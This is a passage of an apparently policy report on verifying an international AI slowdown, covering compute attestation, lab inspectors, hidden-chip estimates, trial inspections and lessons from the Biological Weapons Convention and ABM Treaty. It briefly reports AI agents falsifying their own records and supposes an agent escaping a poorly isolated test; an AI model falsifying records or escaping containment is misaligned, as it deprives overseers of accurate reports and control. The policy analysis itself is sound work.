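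3. Computers there check the data against the codes, so the owner can't substitute something harmless.
4. They test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce such codes. The alternative is to put new devices in the network that connects the chips, which might take only months to design and install. Adding new security features to the chips would take several years. It would also be hard to prove that the features had no hidden purpose, because nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack (2026) is still optimistic in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

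Privacy protections can also slow the detection of cheating. States might insist on a delay between sensitive work and its inspection. A delay that makes inspection acceptable to a military could also make it too slow to deter cheating.

#### Evaluators inside companies

A data centre's records show how much computing a model required, but someone still has to find out what the model can do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a third party such as METR could track a company's internal progress and disclose it before release. This would shorten or even remove the lag, and a company might volunteer because being open makes it easier for its rivals to slow down.

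Companies within one country could accept this arrangement relatively easily, because each would expose its secrets to the evaluator rather than directly to a competitor. The arrangement is much less useful between countries, since Beijing has little reason to believe an American organisation that Washington could pressure, or to invite one in. The evaluators would also need more time and independence than the investigators of the July attack had.

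#### Whole laboratories

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose putting inspectors from each country inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could look at everything, including internal messages, computer code and records of every experiment, but could not change any of it. They could also walk around the offices and data centres and question employees. Choussat and Khoja point out that much of the equipment is already in place, because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

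This is the only one of the four that could soon enforce detailed rules between rival states on automated research. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether they were meant to make AI more capable. They could limit how long agents worked without supervision and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving new releases. They could also allow training for medicine or safety while forbidding it in other areas.

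It also exposes the most. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway: employees change jobs and talk, spies can bribe or coerce them, and states can hack the companies. If that is true, inspection adds little to what a rival can already learn, and Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict that a deal is possible. But leaked information is unlikely to be as useful as an organised inspection with read access to the code. Inspectors would also learn where a laboratory's defences were weak, which would help a government that later wanted to sabotage it.

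Choussat and Khoja compare their plan with the inspections in which Americans and Russians entered each other's bases and counted warheads. The comparison supports the idea that enemies can accept inspection, but those inspectors weren't allowed to read the designers' notes. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors at the missile factories monitored under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 could weigh and scan departing trucks, but couldn't enter the trucks or the factory. The treaty also ended inspections after a set period, partly to limit what each side would learn.

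Harack and colleagues are more cautious about human inspectors. They agree that states could set up such a system fairly quickly, but think its security problems and the possible unreliability of people make it unsuitable as the only means of verifying an agreement. They would combine several imperfect methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose layered verification, with six layers.

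### What sceptics think inspectors would miss

A government could comply fully at every declared site and cheat elsewhere. The next table shows how long different numbers of hidden chips would need to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculated the time for 16 chips, and the other times are scaled proportionally from that figure.

| Hidden H100s | Could others find them? | Time to reach the limit |
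|---|---|---|
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |

At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, a small sum for a superpower. Those chips could complete several runs that break the rule between two updates of the register, but a run 100 times as large would take them more than three years. A secret project trying to overtake the frontier through sheer computing power would therefore need far more chips, and a larger cluster is easier to find. This is why the AI Futures Project's Plan A could tolerate a small share of hidden chips.

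Hidden chips matter more when a developer can do more with each one. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. To keep the same control over capability, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years, and within three years even one chip would be too many. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of research.

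The proposed treaty would ban the research. Large training runs could use only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make important contributions, so monitoring them isn't impossible. It would still be one of the most intrusive parts of the treaty and one of the least certain to work, because inspectors can't detect ideas by physical measurement or satellite imagery.

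Automated research weakens this answer, because watching a few thousand experts achieves less if AI systems can do their work. The draft treaty was written in 2025 on the assumption that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running, so it could concentrate on training, which is easier to check. That assumption no longer holds. Slow cables between chips that stop them from training a large model might still let them run thousands of automated researchers.

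Choussat and Khoja's inspectors would at least look for this kind of work, using AI systems to search the company's records for suspicious activity because people couldn't read them all. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records in July, although nobody had asked them to hide anything. Inspectors would need measurements that the agents couldn't alter, such as each chip's power use and network traffic. A secret team of AI researchers also needs chips, so counting chips limits how large the team can get even when nobody can see its work.

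Harack and colleagues allowed for several of these objections by assuming that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computation within a few years if they tried hard. But a serious five-year effort that began when they wrote would end in 2030, two years after leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research. If those leaders are right, governments that want a regime before then will have to rely heavily on human inspectors and accept the loss of secrets that comes with them.

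### What a trial inspection would have to show

Two companies, or two friendly governments, could test how good inspectors would be by running a trial in which one side deliberately breaks the rules and the other tries to catch it. The violations should include an unapproved training run, a group of agents doing forbidden research and some falsified records. A separate team should hide about 1,000 chips, because Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a search would find a cache of that size.

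The number of violations found in time would matter more than the total number found. If the limit were seven months, inspectors could investigate slowly, but if it were three weeks, a violation discovered only in the next quarterly register would count as a miss. The trial would also have to include the time needed to convince the inspectors' own government, which may want more proof before it gives up a valuable agreement.

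A few successes wouldn't prove much. If the inspectors had to catch more than 53% of cheaters, as in the example with a penalty of 50, catching five out of five would be fairly good evidence that they could, because a team that caught only 53% would do that well about 4% of the time. They would need to catch 29 out of 29 to show with similar confidence that their rate was above 90%.

The trial should also include companies that have done nothing wrong. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen. Real inspectors would make both mistakes, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm would end the regime. If each weekly check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 41%. The trial should therefore test whether a second investigation can clear an innocent company quickly.

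After the inspectors leave, a third team should try to use what the inspectors learned to copy the company's methods or break into its systems. If it succeeds, the organisers could restrict access and repeat the trial to see how many violations the inspectors still catch. Some level of access might pass both tests, which would give negotiators something specific to offer. But a company taking part in an exercise won't hide its violations as well as a government with years to prepare, so a failed trial would be more informative than a successful one.

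## What the Biological Weapons Convention shows

The Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious precedent for rivals giving up a dangerous technology together. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Prior (2026) puts its membership at 189 states in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was expanding its own biological weapons programme when it signed. How encouraging the precedent is depends on what the members thought they were giving up.

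### Why Nixon gave the weapons up first

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the convention existed. A month earlier, National Security Council staff had written a top-secret summary of the choices, now declassified.

| Option | Military value, according to the summary | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | "Highly doubtful at best" | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
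| Keep only agents that incapacitate | None, except perhaps against forces in poor countries | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for both attack and defence | Doubtful for attack | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | The threat required nothing more | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

The staff thought biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control. They were poor for retaliation because a country might not notice a biological attack for some time, and its counterattack would then need more time to infect anyone. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, they would probably add nothing to the damage from nuclear weapons. They also decayed in storage. Replacing the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

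Keeping the weapons was also a political liability. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), the Vietnam War had fuelled public criticism of the programme, and the administration felt an urgent need to respond. Nixon made the announcement at the Army's biological research centre for publicity and boasted that Lyndon Johnson couldn't have achieved it.

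Nixon's decisions on chemical weapons, made the same day, suggest how much military value mattered, because he gave up little that his advisers thought was useful. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) kept lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It also exempted herbicides and tear gas, which American forces were using in Vietnam. It renounced the first use of incapacitating chemicals, but the United States had no effective ones.

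A third motive was to stop the weapons from spreading. Almost any industrial country could make them, and although they added little to a nuclear arsenal, they could be very useful to a country without one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that Nixon was deliberately misleading other countries. American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, but the renunciation implied that germ weapons weren't worth having. The secret summary shows that officials privately doubted the weapons' value too, so the message was at most partly misleading.

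In the report's terms, this was the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma. The United States expected to do better without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. A treaty had the added benefit of discouraging weaker countries from acquiring them.

### A ban without inspectors

The convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. It leaves the ban on using them in war to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It covers agents and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification (Cross, 2021), so a vaccine laboratory can keep dangerous germs. The convention also does not ban research. Britain's original draft did, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

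American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept on-site inspections, and the convention doesn't require any. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No state used this procedure until 2022, when Russia made accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

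The United States expected the disadvantages of biological weapons to outweigh their benefits, so it didn't need inspections to make it comply. But a government that saw some value in the weapons was unlikely to be caught or punished for violating the convention.

The convention also lacked the usual penalty for cheating, a return to the arms race. The United States was unlikely to respond to Soviet cheating by rebuilding weapons it considered useless. The weapons' low value made the convention easy to join, but it also made the threat to abandon it a weak deterrent.

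### Why Soviet leaders thought cheating paid

The fullest account of the Soviet programme is a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, two weapons experts who interviewed some of its former scientists. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the programme lasted 65 years and involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover.

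The Soviet Union came fairly close to giving up biological weapons itself. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a programme that had stagnated by the late 1960s. Some senior officers wanted to end it because they thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and a similar argument had persuaded Washington. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet government decided to expand the programme instead.

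Zilinskas gives much of the credit to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades. He seems to have concluded that only a military programme would get the money. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he wasn't personally interested in the weapons. The other man, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and wanted to save it.

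The two men could also point to an American threat. Genetic engineering was new, and Ovchinnikov probably argued that the Pentagon would use it to create deadlier germs. The Soviet security services told weapons scientists that the American programme had continued in secret. When a Soviet delegation visited the former American facilities in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Access to those sites also didn't prove that the Americans weren't doing the same work elsewhere.

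American conduct made this worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest American intelligence spread false stories of a secret programme after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased their production of anthrax weapons because they believed the United States was making them. The CIA had also kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. But they can't explain the original decision, because Congress exposed the stock only in 1975.

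Soviet planners could imagine uses for the weapons too. The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to see war plans, but they had heard ideas from military colleagues. One was to infect the survivors of a nuclear war, which the General Staff expected to leave the Soviet Union in far worse condition than the United States. Another was to use germs against China, whose huge population worried Soviet commanders after the border fighting of 1969. The American summary had considered an attack alongside or after a nuclear exchange and called the threat "credible but tenuous."

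Signing the convention also fitted Leonid Brezhnev's wider policy. In 1971, he reportedly told the Politburo that the Soviet Union needed Western credit and technology for a while but would continue its massive military programmes. The convention let him improve relations with Washington without giving anything up, as long as the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret.

The Politburo left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence, which relied on intelligence that often exaggerated American strength. The new biological programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. The secrecy kept out foreign spies, and probably also Soviet officials who might have asked whether the weapons were worth the trouble. It is therefore too simple to say that the Soviet state weighed the convention and decided to cheat.

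### Seventeen years to find a witness

Western governments knew little of this when they signed. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over parts of the city and six nearby villages. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove them wrong.

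The first defector from the Soviet programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, 17 years after the convention opened for signature. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention and ordered an end to the offensive work. Zilinskas says that Russian officials have since gone back to calling the programme purely defensive.

A system that relies on complaints works badly when governments also use complaints as propaganda. False accusations had made true ones easier to dismiss. Starting in 1949, Moscow accused the United States of using biological weapons all over the world, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that all of these accusations were fabricated.

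In the last section's example of two companies pacing themselves, cooperation could survive a detection lag of about seven months. Soviet cheating went undetected for nearly thirty times as long, yet the convention survived because the cheating didn't hurt the United States strategically. American security rested on nuclear weapons and conventional forces. The Soviet Union gained no power over the United States from its stock of anthrax, because it had to keep the stock secret and so couldn't use it to deter or intimidate anyone.

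The cheating still put people in danger. The programme tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics and smallpox deadlier, and an accident with either could have killed people in many countries. The convention left the balance of power intact but removed little of the danger from the world's largest programme.

### When members had to pay

In 2001, governments could have added inspections to the convention through a protocol, but the Bush administration rejected it that July. The administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance. It also worried that inspections could expose defensive research and companies' confidential information, which is again the trade-off between inspection and secrecy.

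This is better evidence about whether states will accept burdensome restraints than the convention's large membership is. The United States had given up biological weapons on its own, but it refused a measure that might have exposed valuable secrets. The evidence is not conclusive, because a government willing to accept the burdens of a reliable system might still reject one it expected to fail. The negotiators had not found terms under which the United States would both trust the inspections and accept what they would reveal.

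Formal talks on verification then stalled until 2022, when members created a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the end of August, delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text. They had settled almost all the passages on verification, but these describe what future discussions might cover and don't set up inspections.

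The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding." The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). If that session fails, many governments may be unwilling to fund another four years of talks when they review the convention in 2027.

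### How much carries over to AI

Biological weapons never became widespread, which CBW Events calls an underlying success and credits in major part to the convention. That may be right, since the ban made the weapons more shameful to own and gave governments a reason to refuse dangerous exports. But the American summary said in 1969 that no country was known to regard them as even important to its security. If so, many members would have avoided them without the convention.

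A government reveals little about itself by signing a treaty that requires no real sacrifice. Suppose 30% of governments would make a serious sacrifice to reduce a shared danger. If a treaty requires none, perhaps 99% of them will sign it, along with 95% of the others. A signature then raises the chance that a government would make a serious sacrifice from 30% to only 31%. If a treaty that did require one attracted 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, a signature would raise the chance to 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show why 189 signatures on a biological weapons ban are weak evidence that governments would accept an AI regime that requires serious sacrifices. Limits on missile defence are a better test because both superpowers were building missile defences.

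Governments that saw a use for biological weapons are better evidence of the convention's effect than the many that didn't. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 and built biological weapons in the 1980s. Together with the Soviet case, this suggests that the convention was least effective at restraining the governments that most wanted the weapons.

AI is much more like the weapons those two governments wanted than the ones Nixon gave up. It earns money now and may bring military power later. The convention did not restrict the profitable parts of biology, so a drug company could obey it and keep selling drugs. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the same models that companies sell and armies want, so a cheater would have a lot to gain.

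Cheating on an AI agreement would also do far more harm to the other parties than cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention did. The United States could overlook its doubts about Sverdlovsk, but no government could be so relaxed about a rival's secret superintelligence. One advantage for a regime is that a threat to resume racing would be believable, whereas a threat to rebuild a germ arsenal wasn't.

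AI research most closely resembles biological research in how hard it is to separate dangerous work from legitimate work. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a data centre can train a medical model or one that automates AI research. Nixon's own order allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs when defence required it, and an AI company could similarly describe dangerous experiments as safety work. Biological facilities are easy to hide inside ordinary laboratories. The largest AI training runs are harder to hide, but a group of automated researchers running on a few hundred chips might be about as hard to find as a germ laboratory.

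Both technologies can also harm their owners. That risk ought to encourage restraint, but repeated accidents did not stop the Soviet weapons programme. In 1937, a scientist at a military institute near Moscow caught plague during an experiment and carried it into the city, where he and two other people died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake. In the early 1970s, smallpox from an open-air weapons test infected a scientist on a passing ship, who took it home to a port where several people died. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the government closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. Each time, the leadership could tell itself that the work would be safe somewhere more remote. An AI developer whose agent escapes a badly isolated test could likewise conclude that better isolation would make the work safe.

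## What the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range nuclear missiles. Unlike the ban on biological weapons, it limited something both countries were building. The treaty lasted 30 years despite one serious violation, until the United States gave notice and withdrew.

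### Why a shield could make both sides less safe

By the late 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, and this deterred both from starting a war. If one built missile defences, the other would add missiles until enough could get through again. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in 1972 that limiting defences would reduce "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems."

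Adding warheads was also cheaper than stopping them. Suppose stopping one more warhead costs three times as much as adding one. If one side builds interceptors, its rival can cancel the effect by spending a third as much on warheads, which leaves both sides poorer and as vulnerable as before.

Missile defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, a first strike destroys 80% of the other side's warheads, and a defence can stop 150.

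| What the rival does | Warheads that land without a defence | Warheads that land with one |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks first | 1,000 | 850 |
| Retaliates with what it has left | 200 | 50 |

The defence stops 15% of the warheads that would otherwise land if the rival attacks first, but 75% if the rival retaliates. A leader who thought war was coming would therefore have more reason to strike first, and so would a rival who understood this. Missiles on submarines weaken the effect because a first strike would miss most of them.

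Kissinger had at first seen this as an advantage. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest," because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate against an American first strike. Burr (2001) notes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified documents, that Kissinger worried a president facing heavier retaliation might show less resolve in a crisis.

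### From Glassboro to the signing

American scientists made the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues as early as 1964, according to von Hippel (1989). The Soviet government took longer to persuade. In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey, and had Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, explain over lunch why defences were destabilising.

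Kosygin wasn't convinced. According to the official American summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he replied that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than defensive ones. He was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. He also saw little chance of progress on arms while the Vietnam War continued. Johnson approved a limited American missile defence a few months later.

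The Soviet Union soon had reasons to reconsider its own missile defence. It had planned 128 interceptors around Moscow, but slowed construction in 1968 and finished only 64, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The CIA thought Soviet planners had probably realised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. Expanding it would also have been expensive. Time's *The ABM* described a reported Soviet plan to spend $25 billion on more than 5,000 interceptors.

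The American programme, Safeguard, was struggling too. In August 1969 it survived a tied Senate vote only because the vice president voted for it. In January 1971, Kissinger's staff estimated that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles from a severe attack than no defence would. By then the programme was mainly useful as a bargaining chip.

In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital, perhaps expecting a refusal. The Soviet negotiators liked this, which embarrassed the White House because Congress had little interest in paying for a site in Washington. The Americans then asked for four sites to protect their missiles while the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. The Soviet side thought this absurd. Burr reports that Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites.

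The treaty is decent evidence that rivals can give up a technology they are building, but weaker evidence that they will give up one that works. Both sides had cut back their defences or lost confidence in them before they signed. They were also roughly equal in nuclear strength, so neither could expect to do much better in an open race.

### Rules that bought time

The treaty's central rule barred both countries from building a national missile defence or "a base" for one. The State Department (1972) explained the detailed limits to Nixon.

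| Rule | What it prevented |
|---|---|
| Two sites each, at least 1,300 km apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each | A defence of the whole country |
| New early-warning radars only on the country's edge, facing outwards | Radars that could guide interceptors over the interior |
| No mobile, sea-based, air-based or space-based defences | Rapid expansion beyond the permitted sites |
| No testing of anti-aircraft missiles against long-range missiles | Conversion of weapons that were already in place |

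The treaty let each country have one site to protect its capital and another to protect a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that each country could switch its choice. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site. The United States kept the site at its North Dakota missile field, but soon shut it down because it protected too little to justify the cost.

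Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other technical means. The treaty banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both countries, handled disputes. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

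Satellites were enough to verify the treaty because a national defence needed huge radars to track incoming warheads, and these took years to build. A country could build interceptors indoors, hidden from satellites, but they were useless without the radars. Launch sites were also easy to spot because they were large and fixed.

A rival can answer a violation in time if it can notice and respond before the cheater finishes. Suppose a national defence takes six years to build, and the rival spots the first radars after one year and needs three more to add enough missiles to overcome it. The missiles are ready two years before the defence, so the cheater has spent heavily for no advantage. The treaty's ban on mobile defences and converted anti-aircraft missiles mattered because either could have shortened the time needed to build a defence.

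The treaty allowed research to continue. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher, 1989) argued that Soviet work on strategic defence barely slowed after 1972. Even so, neither side deployed a nationwide missile defence against the other.

The treaty did less to restrain offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. By 1990 each side had more than 11,000 strategic warheads. The total might have been higher without the treaty. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, recalled that Washington had once considered 40,000 to 50,000 warheads to get through Soviet defences.

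### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was far from the border and faced across Soviet territory, so it broke the treaty's rule on early-warning radars. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Soviet officials admitted in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar violated the treaty, but the government didn't say so publicly until October 1989.

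The Soviets seem to have had mundane reasons for building the radar where they did. Arms Control Wonk (2019) reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the radar was for early warning and that its location was convenient and saved money. American critics of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans, including McNamara, also called the radar a violation, which made it harder for Moscow to dismiss the charge as propaganda.

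Under the grim trigger in the earlier models, the treaty would have ended in 1983. The United States instead stayed in the treaty and used other pressure. In 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to leave (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut long-range weapons, and Shevardnadze defended dismantling the radar partly because it would open the way to such a treaty. Work began in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

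It took seven years from the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar to its demolition. The treaty could survive that delay because one badly placed radar was nowhere near a national defence. The dispute still did damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* notes that Krasnoyarsk had strengthened the argument for Reagan to go ahead with his own defences.

### Reagan's plan and the reading of the treaty

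Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. It aimed to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. The treaty banned testing space-based defences, but in 1985 the administration adopted a "broad" interpretation that allowed tests of new kinds of technology.

American officials had argued about the same technologies in 1971. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions, while Kissinger wanted to defer the question because such weapons wouldn't be an operational problem until the 1980s. Nixon told his negotiators to seek a ban on mobile and space-based versions. The ban was easy to concede while nobody could build these weapons, but it led to a bitter dispute once an administration wanted to try.

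The traditional interpretation won, though Moscow had limited influence on the result. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig 2000) mainly credits the US Senate, which objected to a president reinterpreting a treaty without its consent. A law or legislature can therefore help hold leaders to their promises, but a rival cannot control whether it does.

Soviet officials feared that a missile shield would encourage an American first strike, and insisted that the United States keep its research and tests inside laboratories (PIR Center (2024)). The Soviet defence industry saw an opportunity and in July 1985 won approval for a large programme of similar research. Soviet experts then worked out cheaper countermeasures. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, based on the papers of a senior Soviet official, describes plans for missiles with a shorter powered flight, missile bodies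 that spun to spread a laser's heat, decoys, gliding warheads and weapons to attack American satellites.

Most of these used proven technology. They were contingency plans in case the Americans left the treaty or talks on cutting offensive forces failed. Podvig argues that they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts without first getting limits on Reagan's programme. Having a cheap way to respond if the other side defected thus made cooperation safer.

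### How the bargain lost its value to one side

The treaty's limits grew harder to apply as technology improved. In 1993 the Pentagon found that tests of THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, would break the rules as it then understood them. The United States and Russia began negotiating a line between permitted and forbidden systems. The Americans wanted to ban only tests against targets faster than 5 km per second, while Russia also wanted to limit interceptor speeds to 3 km per second. In January 1995, while the talks were still going on, the United States declared THAAD compliant and tested it that April. Podvig notes that the protocols signed in 1997 did not settle whether the treaty permitted the fastest interceptors.

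George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. The formal notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, gave as its main reasons that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The notice didn't accuse Russia of cheating.

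A rough calculation with invented figures shows how these changes could reverse the American decision. The value of leaving the treaty is the benefit of a defence against smaller attackers, minus the expected harm from the main rival's response.

| Year | Benefit of a defence | Chance of a response | Cost of a response | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 5 | 90% | 40 | −31 |
| 2001 | 8 | 30% | 20 | +2 |

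In 1972, an American national missile defence would very likely have set off a Soviet build-up. By 2001, Russia was much weaker and was reducing its missiles anyway, so the United States had less reason to fear a response. The defence also looked more useful, because a small system that couldn't stop a Russian attack might stop a few missiles from North Korea. Burr describes American plans for interceptors in Alaska, tests with radars the treaty prohibited and research on a space-based laser. Russia still valued the treaty, but it could not threaten or offer enough to keep the United States in it.

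An AI regime could end in the same way without anyone cheating. In the first section's example with equal terms, either rival would rather race once its chance of winning passed 57%, so a shift of only about seven percentage points from even odds would end the regime.

Flexible terms would last longer. Suppose the members revise the rules so that each side has the same chance of winning as it would in a race. The leader then always gains from restraint, and the follower gains as long as its chance of winning is above about 18%. The table shows how long each arrangement would last if the odds moved steadily in one side's favour.

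| Terms | Shift that ends the regime | At 2 points a year | At 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 7 points | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |
| Revised to follow the odds | 32 points | 16 years | 16 months |

The ABM Treaty set fixed, equal terms that neither side could change without the other's consent. It lasted because the nuclear balance changed slowly until 1991. To revise the terms of an AI regime, the parties would have to agree regularly on who was ahead. A party that was behind and expected each revision to leave it worse off might start racing immediately, as Fearon's argument about shifting power implies.

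### Whether leaving did harm

At the time, Bush seemed to have left the treaty with few consequences. He repeated a pledge to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed Vladimir Putin's judgement that the withdrawal posed no threat to Russia's security. But Putin couldn't stop the Americans from leaving and wanted good relations with them, so he had reasons to sound unconcerned.

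Russia's later weapons suggest that the harm from the American withdrawal was delayed. The Soviet Union began work on a gliding warhead in 1987 to get past American defences, and tested it twice in 1990. Russia tested the glider again in February 2004 and presented it as part of the Russian response to American missile defence. In 2018, Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a glider, and blamed the American withdrawal.

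That explanation is plausible because the Soviet Union had made contingency plans for this event. But work on the glider began before the withdrawal, and Russia would have modernised its forces in any case. In 1997, while the treaty was still in force, it deployed the Topol-M, a new missile from the same Soviet programme. The withdrawal probably helped some of these projects win money and political support, but it's unlikely to have caused all of them.

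The case is weaker for China. Joe Biden, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned in December 2001 that leaving the treaty would lead China to build a "considerably larger" arsenal than it otherwise would have (quoted by the Acronym Institute). China's arsenal has grown, but by most estimates the main expansion began only around 2020. American defences may be one reason, alongside China's greater wealth and its rivalry with the United States over Taiwan.

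### What AI lacks

The ABM Treaty depended on a stable balance between the two sides and on violations being slow and easy to see. AI partly meets the second condition, because a new data centre for frontier training takes a long time to build and is about as hard to hide as a giant radar.

But existing data centres could support a violation of an AI safety regime. The equivalent would be both superpowers signing the ABM Treaty with radars already built across their territory and promising to use them only for air traffic control. Suppose a government could turn existing chips to forbidden research and gain a decisive lead in six months. If its rival took four months to confirm the violation and six more to catch up, the response would come four months too late. New algorithms, which satellites can't detect, could shorten the time needed to gain that lead.

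A follower in AI may also have no cheap way to cancel the leader's gain. The Soviet Union could answer an American missile shield with decoys and more warheads, without building an equally good shield. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, wouldn't help against a country that secretly broke a regime, because that country would keep its best model to itself.

The present balance isn't very secure either. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models might be small enough for a bargain, but automated research or better Chinese chips could change that within a year. Upsetting the balance of 1972 took nearly two decades and the collapse of one party. Six months' notice of withdrawal would also give much less protection, because a country could gain a great deal in the six months after it left.

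Governments could recover some of the missing time by limiting the number of chips, as Forethought suggested for Plan A. Like the ban on "a base" for missile defence, this would force a cheater to build before it could race. It would cost much more, though, because data centres make money and the radars that the superpowers gave up in 1972 never would have.

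## Whether one regime can satisfy companies, governments and latecomers

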